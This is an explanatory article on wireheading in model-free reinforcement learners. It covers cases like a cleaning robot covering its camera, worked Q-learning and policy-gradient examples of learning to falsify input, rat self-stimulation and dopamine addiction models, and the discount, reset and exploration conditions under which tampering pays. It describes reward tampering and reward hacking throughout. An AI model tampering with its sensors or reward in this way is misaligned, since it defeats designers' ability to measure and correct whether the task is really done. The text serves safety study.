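# Wireheading in model-free reinforcement learners that optimise raw input

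## What is wireheading, and what does it mean to optimise raw input?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) changes its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Designers choose the reward so that it rises when the task goes well. The learner can't directly access how well the task goes. It receives the reward through something physical, such as a camera and its software, a counter in memory, or a person with a button. If the learner's own actions can alter whatever produces the reward, it can get a higher reward without doing the task. Wireheading is the failure in which a learner raises its reward by interfering with the process that measures or delivers it.

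### The loop of action, observation and reward

For example, a cleaning robot might work in a room with some dirty tiles, using a camera that shows the whole floor. At each time step, the robot receives a picture (the observation) and carries out an action, such as moving to another tile or running its brush. A small program then counts the dirty tiles in the new picture and gives the learner the negative of that count as its reward, so the reward is −4 for a picture with four dirty tiles and 0 for a picture with none. No one checks the floor itself. The learner receives both pictures and rewards through the camera and its connections, which make up the input channel.

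A policy is the rule by which the robot acts. For each observation, or each history of observations, it gives every available action a probability. Since an action may pay off only much later, reinforcement learning judges policies by the discounted return,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The value of a state or an action is the learner's estimate of the return that will follow it. A learner that always took the action with the highest current value would never find out about the others, so designers build in exploration, i.e. they make the learner sometimes try actions that it does not currently rate best. One simple scheme takes a random action with some small probability and the top-rated action the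 rest of the time.

A model-based learner has a world model, which predicts what an action would lead to, and it uses those predictions to choose actions. A model-free learner has no world model. It keeps a set of values or action probabilities and adjusts them directly according to the reward it receives. A table of values does predict reward, but it doesn't represent the floor, the brush or the lens, or record why an action has a high value.

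### Two objectives

The robot's designers care about the floor. Let $s_t$ stand for the actual state of the room after step $t$ and $o_t$ for the picture. The true reward $R^*(s_t)$ is the number the designers would assign to the state of the room if they could inspect it: minus the number of tiles that really are dirty. The observed reward $R(o_t)$ is the number that the counting program computes from the picture. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same distinction, with "intended" reward as their term for the true one. A policy $\pi$ then has two scores,

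$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R^*(s_t)\Big], \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(o_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over everything that may happen under the policy.

The learning algorithm optimises the second score, which is what it means to optimise raw input. Its objective is a function of what arrives at the sensor. The state of the world affects this objective only through its effect on the sensor's input, so two rooms that give the same picture give the same reward, even if their floors are very different. The picture also depends on the condition of the camera. Everitt and colleagues write $o_t = O(s_t; \theta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ describes how the features that matter to the task turn into observations at that moment. A designer who assumes that the camera always represents the room in the same way is treating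 $\theta_t$ as constant, but the robot's actions may be able to change it.

Suppose the room starts with four dirty tiles, the robot can clean one tile per step, no new dirt falls, and $\gamma = 0.9$. Cleaning brings rewards of −3, −2, −1 and then 0 at every later step, which gives a discounted sum of −3 − 1.8 − 0.81 = −5.61. Standing still brings −4 at every step, which gives a discounted sum of −40. But the robot can also drop a cloth over its lens in the first step. A black picture shows no dirty tiles, so the counting program returns 0 from that step on.

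| Behaviour | Observed objective | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | −40 | −40 |
| Clean the floor | −5.61 | −5.61 |
| Cover the lens | 0 | −40 |

The two objectives agree exactly for every behaviour that leaves the lens alone, so a designer who never saw the robot use the cloth would have no reason to doubt the reward. Covering the lens ranks first under the observed objective but is no better than standing still under the true one. The observed gain from covering it stays below 6 for any discount factor, because a robot that cleans also soon reaches a reward of zero. The true loss has no such limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$, covering the lens raises the observed return by about 5.96 and lowers the true return from about −5.96 to −400.

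In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward, one that stands in for the true reward, unhackable if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. The tile count fails this test, since switching from cleaning to covering raises its expected return and lowers the expected true return. Given the right experience, the updates tend to increase $J_{\text{obs}}$, but a given robot may never discover the cloth, and a model-free learner need not contain any representation of $J_{\text{obs}}$.

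### Where the word comes from

The word "wireheading" comes from science fiction that drew on physiology. In 1953, James Olds was using a hand-held button to give a rat brief electric shocks to the brain as it moved about an open field. He noticed that it kept going back to where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999). Olds and Milner published the finding in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), and in later experiments rats delivered the current to themselves by stepping on a pedal. Larry Niven took the idea into fiction in "Death by Ecstasy" (1969). In his stories, a wirehead is a person with an implant that stimulates the pleasure centre of the brain, and wireheads usually die because they neglect everything else. The rats in his stories also press the lever and ignore food until they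 die. Writers on AI later used the word for systems that gain access to their own reward channel.

Everitt and colleagues, citing the 1954 experiments, write that the rats became addicted to the button, "even forgetting to eat and sleep". Olds (1958) gave more detail in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reporting rates as high as 7000 presses an hour and one rat that pressed more than 2000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate on waking. How long rats kept pressing depended heavily on where the electrode was. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus continued for as long as they physically could, while those with electrodes in the forebrain slowed down. One of the forebrain rats pressed 1000 times an hour when limited to one hour a day, but only 1000 times in total during a 24-hour session. Well-fed rats endured more painful foot shocks to reach the pedal than rats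 deprived of food for 24 hours endured to reach a meal, but none of these results shows rats starving themselves.

In the longest session, reported in *Continuous opportunity for reinforcing brain stimulation* (Valenstein and Beer, 1964), one rat had uninterrupted access to brain stimulation for 20 days. It averaged 29.2 responses a minute, or about 840,000 presses, and showed no sign of stopping when the experimenters ended the session. A rat cannot live for 20 days without water, so this one must have drunk, and presumably eaten.

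Experiments support a narrower version of the starvation story. When researchers offered rats food and stimulation side by side for a limited time each day, the rats gave up food to the point of starvation. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied the closely related question of how the availability of stimulation affects pressing for food in deprived animals. A later experiment, *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, claims to refute the whole idea. Its rats received continuous stimulation of the medial forebrain bundle, a tract in the brain's reward system, for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, stabilised within one to three weeks, and then gained weight with the current still on. This shows that such stimulation doesn't by itself stop a rat from eating.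 But a machine delivered the current, so no rat had to choose between pressing a pedal and eating, and the experiment doesn't contradict the older result about forced choice. Rats will starve for stimulation only with some electrode sites and some feeding schedules.

The experiment illustrates machine learning well in one respect. Olds's rats did not need to know about electrodes to learn to press the pedal. After two or three presses, they stopped wandering about the box and pressed once or twice a second. The experiment is misleading in other respects. The rats did not find a weakness in their own reward system, because the experimenters had installed both the wire and the pedal. The current also bypasses the senses, so it does not change what the rat sees or tastes, whereas a robot that covers its lens corrupts the input itself, at an earlier stage.

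### Tampering and gaming

Everitt and colleagues classify failures by the stage at which the reward diverges from the task. Reward-function tampering changes the rule or program that calculates the reward. They note that some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a certain sequence of moves, which a capable learner might use to set the score directly. Input tampering leaves the program unchanged but alters the information it uses. In their hypothetical example, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In reward gaming, the measuring process works as built, but the rule rewards states that the designers never meant to reward. For example, a robot that earns a point for every load of dirt it collects could empty its bag on the floor and collect the same dirt again.

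Two grid puzzles in the same paper show how the kinds of tampering differ. In both, the agent is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one puzzle, two special tiles hold the reward weights for rocks and for diamonds, and a weight flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. The policy with the highest observed reward sets both weights to +1 and then gathers both rocks and diamonds. In the other puzzle, the reward rule cannot change, but the agent and the reward program see only four tiles at a time, and each visit to a special tile adds a fake diamond to the view. Everitt and colleagues compare the fakes to pictures taped to the camera lens, which follow the agent wherever it goes. To collect the maximum reward, the agent fills all four visible tiles with fakes and walks to the goal area. Ring and Orseau's "delusion box" is an extreme version of this,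 an imaginary device that lets an agent choose whatever it will observe.

People can also be part of the measuring process. When a user's feedback trains the reward program, Everitt and colleagues count improperly influencing that feedback as reward-function tampering. They mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to get more "likes". This would be a present-day example of such tampering if the hypothesis is true and the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content.

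Everitt and colleagues first exclude gaming from what they call tampering, but later describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which false input fools the reward program. Leo Gao uses different categories in *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, which lists specification gaming, input tampering and reward-function tampering. Gao reserves "wireheading" for direct tampering with the reward signal on its way into the learning algorithm, for instance by setting the memory register that holds it. Everitt and colleagues would call this reward-function tampering, which in their usage includes tampering with the reward program's output.

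Gao separates these failures because they can occur under different conditions. Gaming can occur even if the agent is entirely separate from its environment, as in textbook reinforcement learning. Input tampering requires a reward function that has access to only part of the state. Changing the reward function or the signal requires an embedded agent, meaning one that is itself part of the world it acts on. One commenter on the post would call everything except gaming wireheading, arguing that a model-based design solves all of it, but another commenter disputes this. A simpler reason to prefer the broad sense for model-free learners is that their updates take in a number, and that number can be the same whether the agent tampered with the input, changed the reward function or changed the signal.

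"Reward hacking" is a looser term still. Everitt and colleagues use it for unintended reward obtained for any reason, and Skalse and colleagues define it by comparing only the two returns, regardless of why they diverge. The post *confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes gaming a task from exploiting a misspecified reward, which may or may not occur together.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has tampered with its input or exploited a poor reward rule. Suppose the cleaning robot pushes dirt under a rug. The lens is clear, the counting program is intact, and the camera accurately shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues met the same difficulty with an agent that puts a picture in front of its camera, since that camera also shows what is in front of it. They therefore look at the relation between the observation and the features that matter to the task, and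 call it tampering when the agent pushes that relation outside the range its designers intended. An agent that merely turns its head stays within that range. By this test, the cleaning robot has tampered with its input if the designers meant the camera to show all the dirt in the room, but has exploited a poor rule if they knew rugs would hide some of the floor and still chose to reward visible cleanliness.

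*Defining AI wireheading* describes a similar series of cases, from clear wireheading to a doubtful case, in which a weather-controlling AI earns reward for raising air pressure. The paper classifies it as wireheading if the AI rewrites its reward counter, or seizes the world's barometers and sets them to record high pressure. The same applies if the AI builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in extra air, although every barometer then gives a correct reading of the air around it. The label becomes doubtful only when the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which really does raise the pressure. The rug case is closest to the dome, since in both a small change near the sensor replaces the change that the designers wanted, so by that comparison it is wireheading. The rewards alone cannot determine whether it is. If hiding a tile's worth of dirt takes as long as cleaning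 it, both behaviours earn −3, −2, −1 and then 0, so an update based on these rewards does not favour either. If hiding is quicker, it earns more.

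## How can trial and error teach a learner to falsify its own input?

A model-free learner works from rewards alone, so it learns to tamper with its sensor the same way it learns anything else. If an action interferes with the sensor and a higher reward follows, the learning rule makes that action more likely. The details depend on the rule, and the two basic ones are Q-learning, which learns values, and the policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities directly.

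### What the update rules contain

Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a number $Q(x,a)$ for every action $a$ in every situation $x$. The situation is whatever reaches the learner through its input channel, such as the cleaning robot's picture. Suppose the learner takes action $a$ in situation $x$, receives the reward $r$ and then faces situation $x'$. It computes an error and corrects the old value by a fraction of it:

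$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') - Q(x,a), \qquad Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \alpha\,\delta$$

The first two terms of $\delta$, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action available next, add up to a new estimate of the action's value. Subtracting the old value gives the prediction error, which is how much better or worse things went than the learner expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. Because the learner uses the value of the next situation to correct the value of the current one (bootstrapping), an action can gain value from rewards that arrive many steps later.

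*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) writes the observed reward as $r = d(\check r)$, where $\check r$ is the true reward and $d$ is the function the sensor applies to it. A working sensor leaves $\check r$ unchanged, while a sensor stuck at 2 returns 2 whatever $\check r$ is. The Q-learning update contains $r$, but neither $d$ nor $\check r$, so a reward of 2 changes the table by the same amount whether it is accurate or falsified. Two learners that start alike, take the same actions and receive the same inputs and rewards will finish with identical tables, even if one had a blocked camera throughout.

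Everitt and Hutter have in mind a more sophisticated, model-based agent. In their example, a moderately intelligent chess program tries to win, while a sufficiently intelligent one realises that it can make its sensors report the maximum reward. A Q-learner can't work this out in advance, but it can take the action by chance and receive the reward.

A policy-gradient learner can do without values altogether. Its policy is a formula with adjustable parameters $w$, which gives each action a probability $\pi_w(a \mid x)$. In the simplest version, Williams's REINFORCE, the learner acts for a while, works out the discounted return $G$ that followed each action, and changes the parameters by

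$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid x)$$

where $\nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid x)$ is the direction in which the parameters have to move to make that action more probable in that situation. The baseline $b$ is typically an average of past returns. An action therefore becomes more probable if an unusually high return followed it, and less probable if the return was unusually low.

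The causes of the reward drop out in the derivation of this rule. The probability of a whole history is the product of the probabilities with which the policy chose its actions and the probabilities with which the world, including the camera, responded to them. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms depend on $w$, so the others vanish on differentiation. The method therefore needs no model of the world, but the workings of the camera can affect the update only through the inputs and returns they produce. On average, the updates move $w$ in the direction that increases the observed objective $J_{\text{obs}}$.

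### A worked example

In this invented example, a learner is in situation H, where its sensor works properly, and has two actions. "Work" gives an observed reward of 1 and leaves it in H. "Cover the sensor" gives 0 and leads to situation T, where every step gives an observed reward of 2 and a true reward of 0, whatever the learner does. H and T look different. After 20 steps in T, someone uncovers the sensor and the learner returns to H. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all values start at 0.

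Always working is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Staying in T forever would be worth 20. Covering the sensor gives no reward itself and leads to T one step later, so it is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$. These figures assume that the learner treats the uncovering as an outside interruption, so that even the last update in T bootstraps from the value of T. If the learner treated the uncovering as the end of all reward, the value of covering would settle at about 8 with this learning rate and never exceed the value of working.

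The first attempt at covering earns no credit. The reward is 0 and the learner has never been in T, whose value is still 0, so the error is 0 as well. During the next 20 steps, T itself gains value. Each step changes its value $V$ to

$$V + 0.5\,(2 + 0.9V - V) = 0.95V + 1,$$

which brings it to 12.8 by the end of the stay. None of this reaches the act of covering yet, because the update corrects only the action just taken. On the second attempt, the value of T enters the update, and covering rises to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 12.8 \approx 5.8$. Another 20 steps take T to 17.4, and the third attempt brings covering to about 10.7.

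| Attempt | Value of T at that moment | Value of covering afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12.8 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 10.7 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 14.0 |
| Limit | 20 | 18 |

By this time, a learner with long practice values work at 10, so the value of covering overtakes that of work on the third attempt. The first three attempts had to come from exploration, which may not produce them, but from now on the learner rates covering highest. A learner with less practice at working would switch sooner. After 16 steps of work, for instance, the value of work is only 5.6, and covering overtakes it on the second attempt.

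The value of work then rises too, because a learner that works now can still cover the sensor on the next step. Its limit is $1 + 0.9 \times 18 = 17.2$. Work stays below covering because $1 + 0.9v$ is less than $v$ whenever $v$, the value of covering, is above 10. A designer who inspected the final table would find similar values, 17.2 for work and 18 for covering, and nothing to show that covering does no good.

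A policy gradient method reaches the same result without estimating a value for T. Suppose the learner covers the sensor with a probability of 1% and computes returns over 21 steps. Working for all 21 steps gives a discounted return of 8.9, while spending one step covering the sensor and 20 steps in T gives 15.8. If the baseline is 8.9, the return from covering exceeds it by 6.9. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of covering and the learning rate is 0.1, one such attempt raises the probability from 1% to about 2%.

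This learner credits the first attempt in full, since the return includes everything that came afterwards. It is also less able to distinguish the action that produced the reward from those that merely preceded it. If it did one step of work just before covering the sensor, that step has a return of about 15, so work becomes more probable too. Over many episodes, however, the returns after work average well below those after covering, so covering becomes more probable and work less so. As covering becomes common, the average return and the baseline rise towards 15.8. Covering then returns no more than the baseline, and its probability, now close to 1, stops changing.

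### When the false input looks familiar

In the example so far, the learner could tell T from H. But tampering can falsify the whole observation, as when the robot puts a photograph of a clean room in front of its lens. Let C be the situation in which the room really is clean, which the learner already values at 10 because it gives a reward of 1 per step. Suppose that T looks exactly like C to the learner, and that the tampering also sets the reward, which arrives over a separate connection, to 2.

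A Q-learner uses the same entries for the real C and the fake, so the first attempt at covering brings the value of covering to $0.5 \times 0.9 \times 10 = 4.5$ before the learner has received any forged reward. This value comes from earlier experience with the real C. Even if the photograph brought no reward, covering would still reach 4.5 on the first attempt, and only later attempts would reflect the missing reward.

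With forged rewards of 2, a stay of 20 steps raises the shared value from 10 to 16.4. If the learner doesn't visit the real C in the meantime, the value of covering reaches 9.6 after the second attempt and 13.2 after the third, compared with 5.8 and 10.7 when T looked new. But after the first stay the learner also values the real clean room at 16.4, although staying there is worth only 10, and any action that leads to the real room gains value through bootstrapping. Each step in the real C removes 5% of the remaining excess. Because the real and faked rooms share one entry, its value drifts up and down with the learner's recent experience. If the forged rewards were 0, 20 steps would instead lower the value of the clean room to 3.6. A neural network in place of the table can spread such errors to inputs that are similar but not identical.

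This result depends on the reward having a separate connection. If the reward program used the same picture as the learner, as it does in the cleaning robot, an exact copy of C would produce the same reward as C. Covering would then be worth 9 and would not overtake work.

A Q-learner can fail to exploit a forgery that looks too much like the real input. Suppose that T looks exactly like H. The forged rewards are then credited to whichever action the learner takes in T, usually work. Because the learner can't choose differently in the two situations, each action receives forged rewards in the same proportion to how often it is taken, and work still yields a reward 1 higher whenever the sensor is uncovered. If the learning rate is small enough to average over many visits, Q-learning continues to prefer work. A policy gradient that uses whole returns would still learn to cover the sensor, since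 covering it in the real H is followed by a return of 15.8 and work by only 8.9.

### Corrupting the reward and corrupting the error

In the first version of the example, the value of T levels off at 20, however long the tampering continues, because the learner subtracts its own prediction from what it receives. At a value of 20, a forged 2 matches that prediction, so the error is zero and learning stops. A well-known model of drug addiction describes how interfering with the error after this subtraction can have a very different effect.

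The model rests on the hypothesis that brief bursts of dopamine carry the error $\delta$ in the brain. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons in the classic monkey experiments fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for one, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a fully expected one. Cocaine raises dopamine chemically, however well the animal predicted the drug. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, therefore replaced the usual error with

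$$\delta = \max\big(\gamma^{d}\,[R + V(x')] - V(x) + D,\; D\big)$$

where $V(x)$ and $V(x')$ are the values of the situation the animal leaves and the one it enters, $d$ is the time it spent in the first, $R$ is an ordinary reward from the drug, and $D$ is the chemical surge of dopamine. (Redish discounts the reward as well as the next value, which the Q-learning rule above does not.)

The maximum keeps the error from falling below $D$, even when the value is already far too high. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, point out that each experience of the drug therefore raises its estimated value by at least $\alpha D$. If the drug merely added $D$ to the error, the effect would be the same as adding $D$ to the reward, and the value would rise a little further and stop.

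Suppose we add the same floor to the two-situation example, let T pay only 1 per step, and set $D$ to 0.025, its size in Redish's simulations. The value of T first climbs to its proper level of 10, then gains another 0.0125 at every step. It passes 20 in fewer than 900 steps and keeps rising, whereas a forged reward of 2 could never take it above 20. Input tampering by an artificial learner works like the forged reward, because a covered lens or a stuck counter acts before the subtraction. Values would run away as they do in the addiction model only if the tampering reached the calculation of $\delta$ inside the learner and kept $\delta$ from falling to zero.

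In Redish's simulations, the drug also had an ordinary reward of 1.0, which accounted for early use, while the small surge accounted for the later compulsion. Agents chose the drug more often with experience, but a large enough alternative reward could still draw them away. They also became less sensitive to the drug's cost than to the cost of natural rewards. None of this requires the drug to become more pleasant. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, cites experiments in which changing rats' dopamine altered how strongly a reward reinforced behaviour but not their facial expressions of pleasure.

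Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without limit. In one variant, he multiplied all rewards and surges by a factor that shrank by 1% with each dose. This limits the sum of the surges to 100 times the first one, so the values stay finite. Dezfouli and colleagues found this solution unsatisfying because it was unclear how the shrinking factor would benefit decision-making. Their model subtracts a reference level from the error, and repeated drug use slowly raises this level. As it rises, the floor on the error falls, so the drug's value stops growing and eventually declines. The higher reference level also reduces the effect of natural rewards. In Redish's model, the effect of natural rewards did not change, although studies of cocaine addiction report such changes.

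### How well the addiction model has held up

The clearest test of the floor on $\delta$ is an effect called blocking. If a tone already predicts food and a light is then added, animals learn little about the light, because the food is expected and $\delta$ is zero. If a drug keeps $\delta$ above zero, the light should gain value anyway. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and instead found normal blocking.

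Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, tried again with nicotine. They suspected that cocaine was a poor test because it inhibits the firing of the neurons that release dopamine, even though it keeps dopamine from being reabsorbed. Nicotine strengthens those neurons' bursts. They may be right, but Redish had built his model on assumptions about cocaine. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. After ten sessions with one cue and four with a second cue added, the rats could press a lever to turn on the second cue. With food, 59% of presses went to that lever if the first cue had already predicted the food and 69% if it had not, which is the usual blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 57% and 55%, which did not differ significantly.

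That is uncertain support for the floor, because neither nicotine group favoured the lever significantly more than chance. The rats may have learned too little about the second cue for blocking to show. The study relies more on the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. Their presses fell from 91% for the first cue to 74% for the second, which was not a significant drop. In eight comparable food rats, presses fell significantly, from 92% to 66%. Failure to detect a drop in seven animals is weak evidence that there was none. Redish later described the outcome as normal blocking in most of the nicotine rats and none in the high responders, "exactly as predicted", but the published comparison does not support so strong a claim.

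Another experiment conflicted with the model more directly. Marks and colleagues (2010) trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the data did not fit that prediction. Redish, who reports the result, suggests that most rats in such experiments maintain a preferred level of the drug, and that runaway value may occur only in the minority that become addicted.

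The maximum in the equation also implies, implausibly, that the value of taking the drug rises even if a painful shock follows immediately. The shock makes $R$ strongly negative, but the error is still at least $D$. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* objects that models of this kind make punishment useless from the very first doses, whereas animals become insensitive to it only after prolonged use.

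Evidence on dopamine is mixed. The model predicts two surges in an experienced animal, one at the cue and one at the drug, and Redish notes that later recordings found both, though in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the brain's reward system. But Neuroscience News' *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System* describes a study in which people with cocaine addiction had weaker neural signals of prediction error, which is closer to the general blunting in the revised model. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* disputes the premise that brief dopamine bursts carry a model-free learner's error, but allows that the much longer release caused by drugs might still give cues excessive value. *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) still calls a persistent positive error a leading hypothesis.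 These disputes about brains don't affect the arithmetic of an error that can't fall below a minimum.

*Disordered gambling* raises a different objection, that the model treats drugs as uniquely addictive although gambling seems to involve comparable learning. A slot machine supplies no chemical surge, so $\delta$ can fall to zero or below as usual. Redish and his colleagues addressed this case in *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007), with an agent that also learns which situations to treat as the same. Wins raised a situation's value, but losses could lead the agent to classify what it faced as a different situation. Those losses then didn't count against the original situation, so its inflated value survived.

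## When does the failure arise, and why do many agents never show it?

The learner in the two-situation example had every opportunity to tamper with its sensor. One of its actions reached the sensor, it tried that action several times, and the forged reward was high and lasted for 20 steps. Many agents lack at least one of these opportunities, so they never tamper even if their objective favours it. A model-free learner comes to prefer tampering when five conditions hold together:

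1. Some sequence of its actions reaches the input channel.
2. Exploration produces that sequence, usually more than once.
3. Tampering brings more observed reward than the task, after discounting and any costs.
4. The effect lasts long enough for the updates to credit the actions that caused it.
5. The learner is still learning when tampering is possible.

### Reaching the input channel

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes wireheading as a risk for agents that can act broadly enough, such as a game-playing agent that could tamper with the sensor that counts its score. A chess program that can only output legal moves can't do this, however long it trains, if its moves don't affect the code that computes the score. But an agent can sometimes affect more than its list of actions suggests, as the Super Mario bug shows. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*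 (2025) looks for a remedy in architectures where agents do not control their reward signals and cannot gain control of them.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives two reasons why the algorithms of its time did not wirehead. They usually had no access to their own workings, and they were not smart enough to understand their own architecture, which it presents as the more important reason. Lack of access does prevent tampering, but a model-free learner can tamper without understanding its architecture. The same work notes that reinforcement learning algorithms learn about bad states only by visiting them. They learn about high-reward states the same way, so a model-free learner may take a long time to discover tampering.

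Everitt and colleagues, however, argue that people can see how tampering would lead to reward, and that there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system could not predict this too. Such a system could tamper without first discovering the reward by accident, which a learner with only a table of values has to do.

### When tampering pays

Suppose that honest work brings an observed reward $r_w$ at every step. Tampering has a one-off cost $c$ at the start and brings nothing for $k$ steps, but then brings $r_t$ at every step for ever. The return from working is $r_w/(1-\gamma)$. The forged rewards would be worth $r_t/(1-\gamma)$ if they began at once, and the delay multiplies this by $\gamma^k$. Tampering therefore has the higher return if

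$$\gamma^k \frac{r_t}{1-\gamma} - c > \frac{r_w}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma^k r_t - (1-\gamma)\,c > r_w.$$

In the two-situation example, $k = 1$, $c = 0$, and the rewards are 2 and 1, so covering the sensor is worth more than working if $2\gamma > 1$, or $\gamma > 0.5$. At a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.4$, covering is worth 1.33 and working is worth 1.67. A learner with that discount factor would keep working even after trying covering many times.

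A higher discount factor makes tampering worthwhile even when it takes longer or carries a larger penalty. With the same rewards and no penalty, tampering is worthwhile if it takes up to 6 unrewarded steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and up to 68 at $\gamma = 0.99$. With one unrewarded step, it is worthwhile at any penalty below 8 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and below 98 at $\gamma = 0.99$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the delay and the one-off penalty drop out of the inequality, and tampering is worthwhile whenever $r_t$ exceeds $r_w$. Designers often choose a high discount factor so that the learner will work towards distant results, but this also makes elaborate tampering more attractive.

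The formula assumes that the reward from honest work never catches up with the forged reward. In the cleaning robot's case it does, so a one-off penalty of 6 would make covering the lens not worthwhile at any discount factor. Penalties can also work in practice. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) found that a modest penalty for resetting the reward signal restored task performance in experiments with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method.

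### What a reset of the sensor changes

If someone restores the sensor after $n$ paid steps, the learner has to tamper again to get more forged reward. The return $V$ from doing this over and over satisfies

$$V = -c + \gamma^k r_t\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{k+n}\,V,$$

where the last term is the discounted return from starting again. Tampering pays if $V$ exceeds $r_w/(1-\gamma)$. For the example, with one unpaid step and a discount factor of 0.9, steady work is worth 10, and the results are as follows.

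| Paid steps before each reset | Return from repeated tampering at no cost | Cost per attempt below which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | it never pays |
| 2 | 12.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 15.7 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 17.8 | 6.9 |
| no reset | 18 | 8 |

Resetting the sensor after 20 steps hardly reduces the return from tampering. Resetting it after one step removes the incentive at every discount factor below 1, because tampering then yields rewards of 0 and 2, which add up to the same total as two rewards of 1 but arrive later.

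A shorter effect is also harder to learn from. Suppose the Q-learner from the example treats the restored sensor as an ordinary next situation and already values work at 10. With the same learning rate of 0.5, the value of covering overtakes that of work on the fourth attempt if each stay in T lasts 20 steps, but only on the ninth if each stay lasts 2. Covering still yields more total reward, but the learner has more chances to stop trying it before the table reflects this.

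Resets also help the learner discover that tampering yields more reward, because they let it try again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent that loses an Atari game gets to play the same game again. If no one uncovers the sensor, one accident corrupts the input permanently. The learner then doesn't return to H, so it never again updates the value of covering the sensor, and it stops working without having learned to prefer tampering.

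Short training episodes can remove the incentive to tamper. Suppose that each episode lasts $N$ steps, that everything resets at the end, and that the learner doesn't discount within an episode. Suppose also that the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for doing the task and 2 per step after tampering, with no penalty for tampering. If tampering takes $k$ steps without reward, it gives a higher return only if $2(N-k) > N$, i.e. if $N > 2k$. An agent that needs 10 steps to reach the sensor therefore gains nothing by tampering in episodes of 20 steps or fewer. If the designers later let the same agent run for 1000 steps at a time, tampering gives a higher return, but the agent will discover this only if it is still learning.

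### How exploration limits discovery

Consider a Q-learner with four actions that takes the one it rates best 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It picks any particular action that it does not prefer with a probability of $0.1 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{40}$. If tampering requires three such actions in a row, the chance of producing the sequence is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{40}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{64{,}000}$$

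each time the learner is in a position to start. Even after 64,000 opportunities, there is still a 37% chance that it has never happened. A sequence of six such actions would come up about once in 4 billion attempts.

These odds improve if part of the sequence overlaps with the task. When the learner's usual route already takes it to the sensor and only the last action is unusual, the chance is about one in 40. An untrained learner has no preferences yet and chooses all four actions equally often, so it produces a given sequence of three about once in 64 attempts. A tampering act may therefore occur in the first minutes of training and become a thousand times rarer once the learner knows the task.

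A Q-learner usually has to discover the three-action sequence more than once before it learns to repeat it. Once it rates the final action best in the situation where that action is available, it has to find only the first two by exploration, which happens about once in 1600 attempts. Once it also prefers the second action, it needs only one exploratory action. The first success may therefore take far longer than all the later ones together, if the learner can tell the intermediate situations apart.

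The starting values also matter. Designers sometimes set all values high so that the learner tries everything. If every value in the two-situation example starts at 20 instead of 0, one step of work lowers the value of work to 19.5. The value of covering is still 20, so the learner covers the sensor on its second step, without any random action.

A policy gradient learner has no separate rule for exploring and samples its actions from its current policy. Suppose that it chooses once per episode between 21 steps of work and covering the sensor, starts with a 1% chance of covering, and has a learning rate of 0.1 and no baseline. Each episode of work has a return of 8.9, which is positive, so the update makes work more likely and covering less likely. After 1000 episodes of work, the chance of covering is only about 0.1%. About 8% of such learners would complete their first 1000 episodes without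 ever covering the sensor, compared with 0.004% if the chance had stayed at 1%. A baseline of 8.9 would remove the drift, because it would equal the return from work and make the update zero.

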